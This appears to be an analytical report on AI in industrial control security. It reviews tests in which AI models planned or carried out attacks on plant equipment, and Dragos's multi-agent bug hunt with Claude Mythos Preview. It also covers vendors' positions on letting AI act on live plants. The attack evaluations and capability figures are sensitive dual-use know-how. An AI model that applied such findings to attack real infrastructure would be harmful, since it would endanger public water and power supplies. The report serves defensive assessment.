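The models met all eight objectives, but that score leaves out how often they failed along the way. Firewalls and other automatic defences slowed them or flagged unusual activity, and on one run a local setting blocked a motor from starting. Pogorelec doesn't describe a security team trying to remove the models from the system. The models also needed a person's approval before any physical action, so the test didn't show what they would do unsupervised. Moving a robotic arm is also simpler than, say, making it spoil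 a product without the operators noticing.

Frenos, an OT security company, tested planning on a larger scale. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a given objective. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. The strongest foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused to help.

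The models only had to plan the attacks. If a plan has seven steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 48% of the time. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, the figure rises to 93%, so the ability to recover that Booz Allen's test showed matters a great deal. But in a working plant, each retry gives staff another chance to notice the attack, and a failed attempt may break the equipment. The researchers also gave Frenos's models their information about the target, which a real attacker would have to collect.

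Frenos's founder, Harry Thomas, says a better setup could have improved the scores. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, supports him. The institute tested seven models on simulated attacks against an office network and an industrial control system. Performance kept rising as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore partly reflect how little computing power the testers let the models use.

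### Stopping a machine and steering a process

Dragos can seem to contradict itself about how much skill an attacker now needs. In April Wylie wrote that a real attack on a desalination plant would take months of work. In May Dragos wrote that an attacker needs less skill and knowledge of OT as AI tools improve. Samuel Linares of the consulting firm Accenture went further in November, saying that AI could guide even someone who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things" (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*).

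Much of the conflict arises because the sources are describing two different tasks. An attacker who wants to disrupt a plant has to make a controller stop or malfunction, and doesn't much care what happens next. Forescout's researchers disabled a PLC without meaning to. An attacker who wants a particular physical result has to know what the equipment will do, how the safety systems will respond and what the operators will see. AI has clearly made disruption easier, but Wylie was writing about attacks meant to produce a particular physical result.

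An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Help Net Security points out that the hard part was knowing the process well enough to predict that the compressors wouldn't survive. It took the case from a Kaspersky roundup of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which had reached the machinery.

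AI can plausibly supply the general part of that knowledge. Thielemann, an expert quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, worries that anyone determined enough can now learn about control loops from public drawings and manuals. An attacker could learn from a manual how chlorine dosing works, but not the size of one plant's pump or where its operators have set the alarms. For that, the attacker needs the plant's own records or time inside its network. AI can read stolen records much faster than a person can, so I would expect the months Wylie describes to shrink most for an intruder who already has those records.

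None of the autumn tests measured this. A better test would give models a realistic simulation of a water plant, with working safety systems and operators on duty, and ask them to cause one specific physical result, with human engineers attempting the same task for comparison. Until someone runs such a test, "months" remains an experienced analyst's estimate, made in April before the Booz Allen and Frenos results.

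The distinction is also less reassuring than it sounds, because sewage in a town's streets is a serious problem whether or not the attacker planned it. Crude attacks are harder to aim, but they can still hurt people, and more attackers can carry them out.

### How the firms changed their tone

Dragos was already concerned about industrial attacks before AI became the main subject. In its annual report at the start of 2026, the company said that attackers had begun mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure during 2025 and that it was tracking 26 threat groups, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In April and May, it was sceptical about AI's part in the danger.

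By 10 September Robert M. Lee was presenting a webinar on what Dragos called the "AI era". Dragos calls AI the fastest shift yet in the history of threats to OT in its description of *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), but still promises to separate what is real from hype and to explain what the Monterrey intrusion "does and doesn't prove". Dragos had already said in May that AI speeds up attacks, but by September it thought the speed mattered more. Lee also drew on unpublished work with AI laboratories, which may justify the stronger language, but outsiders can't examine it.

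Forescout revised its advice more openly. After earlier research on advanced PLC attacks, it had told owners that such issues "should likely not be near the top of your priority list". In September it said they should reconsider because of progress in AI, and that "hard to exploit" was becoming a weaker reason to put off dealing with a flaw. Its own experiment had gone slowly, but it changed its advice because it expects the next models to need less help.

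Nozomi Networks dismissed ZionSiphon, but it says in *Zero-Days at AI Speed*, its webinar for defenders, that frontier models are speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws in OT. Both claims can be true, since finding a flaw in a product takes different knowledge from dosing chlorine. By 17 November, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition was also warning that AI-enabled attacks were accelerating threats to industrial controllers, The IT Nerd reported.

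Some recent claims go further than the measurements support. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach in November that attackers can now afford to write code for a single target because it costs them "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He may not have meant the figures literally, and some scripts probably are that cheap. But when Forescout adapted one exploit to one PLC two months earlier, the final stage alone cost nearly 180 times as much and took about 170 times as long, even with an expert's help.

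## Where do they think AI helps defenders, and how far do they trust it?

The industrial security firms recommend AI for sorting alerts, answering analysts' questions, ranking vulnerabilities and finding flaws in software. In all four jobs, a person can check the result before anything in the plant changes. Most of the firms resist letting AI act on a live plant by itself.

### Why SANS put the basics first

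In a post for the SANS Institute on 28 May 2024, Dean Parsons, a SANS instructor who also runs a consulting firm, wrote that clients often asked him whether AI was among the first five things they should install to protect a plant. He answered "No, (but it depends, a little)". He told them to train an industrial security team and put the Five Critical Controls in place as fast as possible, and only then to consider AI. In his sample timetable, a plant builds its team in 6 to 12 months and phases in AI over the following 12 to 24 months.

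The order makes practical sense because AI can't spot odd commands on a network without monitoring, the third of the five controls. Parsons also noted that nearly 40% of compromises of industrial control systems came through the office network. Segmentation and secure remote access make that route harder to use, and neither requires AI.

A small utility may never finish the five controls, though, and AI can help with some of them. Claroty's *Understanding AI-Powered Cybersecurity in OT Environments* recommends using AI to identify the devices on a plant's network. Parsons acknowledged that AI could provide such help but expected only moderate gains. Plants with the fewest security staff have the most to gain from AI, but they are also the least able to check its work.

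### Sorting alerts and answering questions

Plants use AI mostly to monitor and advise. In the Takepoint survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored, 33.8% of respondents reported using it for threat detection and alerts, and 22.2% for responding to incidents and sorting them by urgency. Only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function.

In *ICS/OT Cybersecurity & AI*, the sequel to his 2024 post, Parsons describes how this could work at an electric substation. AI detects unusual traffic between an engineering workstation and the PLCs and alerts the security team, since the traffic could mean someone is changing the PLCs' logic. A person then decides what to do.

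The firms disagree about how much detection to leave to AI. Dragos' *AI for OT Security* warns that "AI-only threat detection generates noise that masks real threats". In the Dragos product, rules based on the behaviour of known attackers raise the alert and AI then explains it. Claroty recommends AI that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, and Nozomi also uses machine learning to find anomalies. Rules based on known attackers can miss a new method of attack, while a model that flags everything unusual will also flag a contractor doing annual maintenance.

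Dragos calls AI a "force multiplier" for analysts and says it isn't meant to replace them. This is the first of three principles in the company's *Building AI for OT Security*. The others are that AI works best when combined with good industrial data and expert knowledge, and that customers own their data. Dragos applies these principles in its assistant, EmberAI, which draws on the company's records of hacking groups, industrial protocols and past incidents, and runs inside the customer's own installation. Dragos (2026) says that customer data never leaves that environment and that analysts can audit every recommendation. Customers can also connect an outside AI model to the platform, but they then have to arrange data protection themselves.

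Suppose an alert shows that a workstation has loaded a new program into the PLC that doses chlorine. An analyst could ask EmberAI what the PLC controls, which hacking groups have tampered with PLC programs and what to check next. The analyst would still have to ask the engineers whether one of them had planned the change.

Dragos's promises for this kind of tool have grown. Before EmberAI existed, Dragos said it aimed to turn IT analysts into "proficient entry-level OT security analysts". When EmberAI launched, Robert M. Lee wrote in Dragos's *What If Every Cybersecurity Analyst Had Ten Years of OT Experience?* that IT analysts could now work "as if they have a decade of OT". Dragos published no test results with either statement.

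The larger promise is also hard to reconcile with the company's main safeguard, that a person makes the final decision. This safeguard protects the plant only if the person can recognise a bad answer, and someone who needs the assistant to supply ten years of experience often can't. Dragos could measure the problem by giving IT analysts recorded incidents, planting some wrong advice among EmberAI's answers and counting how often the analysts follow it.

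Wrong advice from AI is fairly common in security generally. *Survey* (2026), from the accountants' institute WICPA, summarises a SANS poll, not specific to industrial plants, in which 63% of practitioners reported significant AI shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Some of that rise may reflect wider use, since the share actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78%.

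### 120 hours of analysis in ten minutes

Insane Cyber, a smaller OT security company, makes the most striking claim about speed. Its *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* says that a frontier model produced a solid first pass at a real industrial investigation in about ten minutes. The company's chief executive, Dan Gunter, estimated that his best analyst would have needed about 120 hours.

This is a vendor's account, and Gunter gave it in a conversation with Rob Bair of Anthropic, which sells frontier models. Nobody timed an analyst on the same case or published a comparison of the errors. The company says an expert then spends about an hour judging the model's work. Counting that hour reduces the speedup from the 720 times implied by the headline to about 100 times. It shrinks further if the expert finds a serious mistake and has to redo part of the analysis.

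The company acknowledges that a model given data from a mine's powerhouse without any explanation may misidentify the site as a power substation because of the familiar electrical equipment, then base the rest of its analysis on that error. Models can also confuse industrial protocols that share the same network port.

Insane Cyber therefore divides an assessment into 11 to 15 stages and finishes each before the model builds on it. For instance, staff complete the list of devices before the model draws conclusions from it. They also label each conclusion as observed, inferred or assumed. An observation must point to a specific piece of network traffic. Any prediction of a dangerous physical event goes straight to a licensed engineer.

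By default, the model in the company's monitoring product receives only summaries such as addresses, traffic patterns and threat matches. Customers can choose to give it the traffic itself. Limiting the data protects the plant's secrets but makes the model less likely to identify the powerhouse as belonging to a mine.

### Ranking vulnerabilities

All three big firms endorse AI for deciding which software flaws to deal with first. The official severity scores are a poor guide. SecureWorld reports that 25% of advisories in 2025 contained incorrect scores and 26% offered no patch. Even a correct score doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the affected device or what the device does.

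AI can combine the list of devices, the network layout and reports of recent attacks. In Parsons's substation, it would rank a flaw in a protection relay above one in a less important device, because the relay flaw could interrupt the power supply. Dragos sorts flaws into "Now, Next, Never" and may recommend segmentation instead of a patch. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* recommends patching devices at the edge of the network quickly, but says speed isn't critical for a PLC deep inside the plant.

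Having AI produce a ranked list of flaws is riskier than it looks, because a wrong ranking is harder to notice than a false alarm. If the tool puts a reachable flaw under "Never", nothing reveals the mistake until someone exploits the flaw. Owners could test a tool by having it rank last year's flaws, using only the information available at the time, and checking where it placed the ones attackers later used.

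### Dragos tests Claude Mythos Preview on its own software

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in their own software. Dragos joined to test its own products. Its monitoring platform sits inside customers' industrial networks, so a flaw in it could help an attacker get past their defences. In its announcement, Dragos called the model a new tool for its established research, "not a substitute for it".

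The model found possible flaws easily, but most of them were wrong. In Dragos' *Refuted by Default*, the engineer Garrett Bladow explains that a model might report a dangerous piece of code without noticing that a login check elsewhere keeps strangers away from it. Dragos built a process to catch such errors:

1. **Map.** Dragos records where outsiders can enter the system, which parts trust each other and what defences already exist.
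2. **Hunt.** AI agents report every plausible flaw, under orders not to filter. Dragos then merges the duplicates, because an early run had spent 720 checks on about 40 distinct problems.
3. **Refute.** Other agents try to prove each claim wrong. They see the location and estimated severity of the flaw but not the first agent's reasoning, and they reject the claim if they are unsure.
4. **Prove.** An agent has to make the attack work three times, each time from a clean copy of the system.
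5. **Judge.** A final agent looks for exaggeration and hidden assumptions, and its criticism goes into the report unedited.

Dragos says that hiding the first agent's reasoning from the checker improved the results more than everything else combined. A checker that reads a persuasive explanation tends to believe it.

The largest run used about 6,900 agents over three days to cover all of the company's own code in one release of the platform. The agents examined 2,094 candidate flaws, refuted about 79% and passed the remaining 440 on for triage. If an engineer would have needed half an hour to dismiss each refuted flaw, the checking saved about 20 weeks of one person's work.

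Dragos then looked for attack chains, which combine several flaws to take an intruder further than any one flaw would. It tested ten on a running system. Five worked fully, four worked in part and one failed. Dragos had rated eight critical after reading the code, but only two kept that rating. One fell to medium because its second step relied on network behaviour that the installed configuration didn't allow. Dragos gives final ratings for all ten chains but also says the judge rejected one, so its figures are slightly inconsistent.

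Claroty's *When Time Collapses* had argued that with models like Mythos, "if a system is vulnerable in theory, it is vulnerable in practice" almost immediately. The Dragos results contradict this, because half of the chains that looked sound in the code didn't fully work on the real system.

The checking also caught a mistake by Dragos's own experts. Before using its methods on new code, the company tested them on six serious findings it already knew about. A checking agent tried one of the six attacks and found that the software had blocked it by default for several versions, so Dragos corrected its answer key.

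An error in the set-up did more damage than any mistake by the model. Dragos used 748 agents and 68.7 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in one run and confirmed no flaws. The test account didn't have permission to reach the code under test, so every attack failed. After fixing the account, Dragos tried the same candidate flaws again and confirmed 12, four of them critical, using 3.7 million tokens. A company that stopped after the first run might have concluded that its software was safe.

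### What the Dragos trial leaves open

The checking was independent only in that separate agents reviewed each claim. The agents were all Dragos's own, and only Dragos reported the results. Dragos doesn't estimate how many real flaws the checkers rejected. They may have rejected a fair number, because they threw out anything doubtful and a method could pass the early test after missing two of the six known findings.

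Dragos also doesn't say how many of the 440 remaining findings were real. It gives more detail on another part of the trial, in which it attacked a running system. Removing duplicates and errors reduced 1,174 raw findings to 313, and the agents produced a working attack for 86. Dragos says it has fixed all the flaws it identified.

The company also had its own source code, design documents and test systems, while an outside attacker would usually have only the finished program and public manuals. Dragos argues that the same model therefore helps the defender more. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. Dragos could test it by giving the model only what a customer receives and counting how many of the 86 flaws it finds again.

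The result also can't be applied to a plant's controllers. Dragos tested security software, which it can copy, attack and delete as often as it likes. Testing a PLC usually requires the physical device and can permanently disable it, as Claude did to one in Forescout's experiment.

Dragos already uses a smaller version of the process in its daily work. When a developer finishes a change, AI checks the new code and whatever it affects, which typically takes eleven minutes and costs five dollars. These checks may be more useful than the big searches, because Dragos can fix a flaw before any customer has installed it.

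### Plants can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them

Moreno Carullo, the founder and technology chief of Nozomi Networks, welcomed Mythos but argued that finding flaws faster helps a plant less than an office. He wrote that the owner of an industrial system has to understand what the system does, what an attack could affect and which fixes are feasible, and that sometimes nobody can install a patch.

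Suppose a plant has a maintenance outage every six months and can test and install 20 patches in each. If researchers find 50 relevant flaws a year, 10 remain unpatched. If AI raises that number to 500, 460 remain. A flaw disclosed at a random point between outages waits three months on average for the next one, while SecureWorld gives 24 days as the median time from disclosure to a public exploit in 2025.

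Claroty makes a similar argument and adds that manufacturers need a long time to produce a patch because they have to test and certify it for safety. It expects AI to eventually help manufacturers write much safer software, after a risky period in which attackers move faster. Both firms recommend segmentation and tighter remote access for equipment that owners can't patch. Claroty sells products for both, but the advice still makes sense because owners can take either measure without waiting for the manufacturer.

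Anthropic accepts much of this. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the first 50 or so partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Many partners also use Mythos to write the patches. That speeds up the manufacturer's work, but the plant still has to wait for an outage to install them.

Carullo also complained that the organisations with long experience of industrial security appeared to be missing from Glasswing. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water. *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willing, 2026) reported on 21 July that Nozomi had joined, and by then Dragos was a member too.

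Their membership only partly addresses the complaint. Nozomi Networks says it will look for flaws in its own platform, as Dragos did. Carullo was most concerned about systems such as PLCs, which run unusual software on special hardware. Their manufacturers are better placed to test them than either security firm, because they have the source code and can issue patches.

### Letting AI act on a live plant

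In 2024 Parsons advised owners not to let AI block network traffic, because it might mistake a legitimate command for an attack. In his second post he advised against automatic blocking in plants "with or without AI". He objects to automatic blocking itself, so a more accurate model would weaken his objection but not remove it.

Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. If a tool checks 10,000 legitimate engineering commands a year and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it blocks ten a year. At a plant that is attacked once in ten years, the tool would make 100 harmful mistakes for each attack it could prevent.

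Nozomi, like Dragos, wants a person to decide. It recommends "human-supervised AI" and warns against letting AI change operational systems unsupervised. Claroty allows slightly more autonomy and would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks that staff can reverse.

"Reversible" needs a careful definition, however, because staff can restore a blocked connection in seconds but can't undo what happened in the meantime. If a chlorine pump stops when it loses its signal, and water flows at 100 litres a second, a ten-minute interruption lets 60,000 litres through without a proper dose. Even looking for devices carries some risk, and Nozomi warns that many industrial devices can't tolerate aggressive scanning. Claroty's AI agent, Claire, is meant to query equipment as well as listen to traffic. Hill (2026), in *Claroty reveals Claire*, reported in June that Claroty had announced the agent's release,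 but Claroty's own post says the company "is building" it.

In *Three Ways AI Secures Operational Technology*, by contrast, Darktrace offers plants an automatic response that cuts off only the suspicious behaviour and lets the equipment keep running. For each device, customers can require human confirmation or let the system act on its own. That answers part of Parsons's objection, but the system can still be wrong about which behaviour is suspicious.

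Speed is the best argument for automatic action. In Booz Allen's test, one AI attack reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and at three in the morning a plant may need longer than that to find someone with authority to respond. Nozomi proposes that managers agree beforehand which remote connections staff may cut immediately, which parts of the network they may isolate, and which steps need approval from operations.

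Nozomi writes about decisions by people, but the same list could set the limits for AI. A water company might let software disable a contractor's remote access on its own if the plant can run without the contractor, but keep a person in charge of anything that could interrupt commands to the chlorine pump. Few plants have got as far as testing such a rule. In the Takepoint survey, only 5.0% of respondents had an AI agent in production for any OT security function, and 7.6% had tested their protections against tampering with AI tools and were very confident in them as a result.
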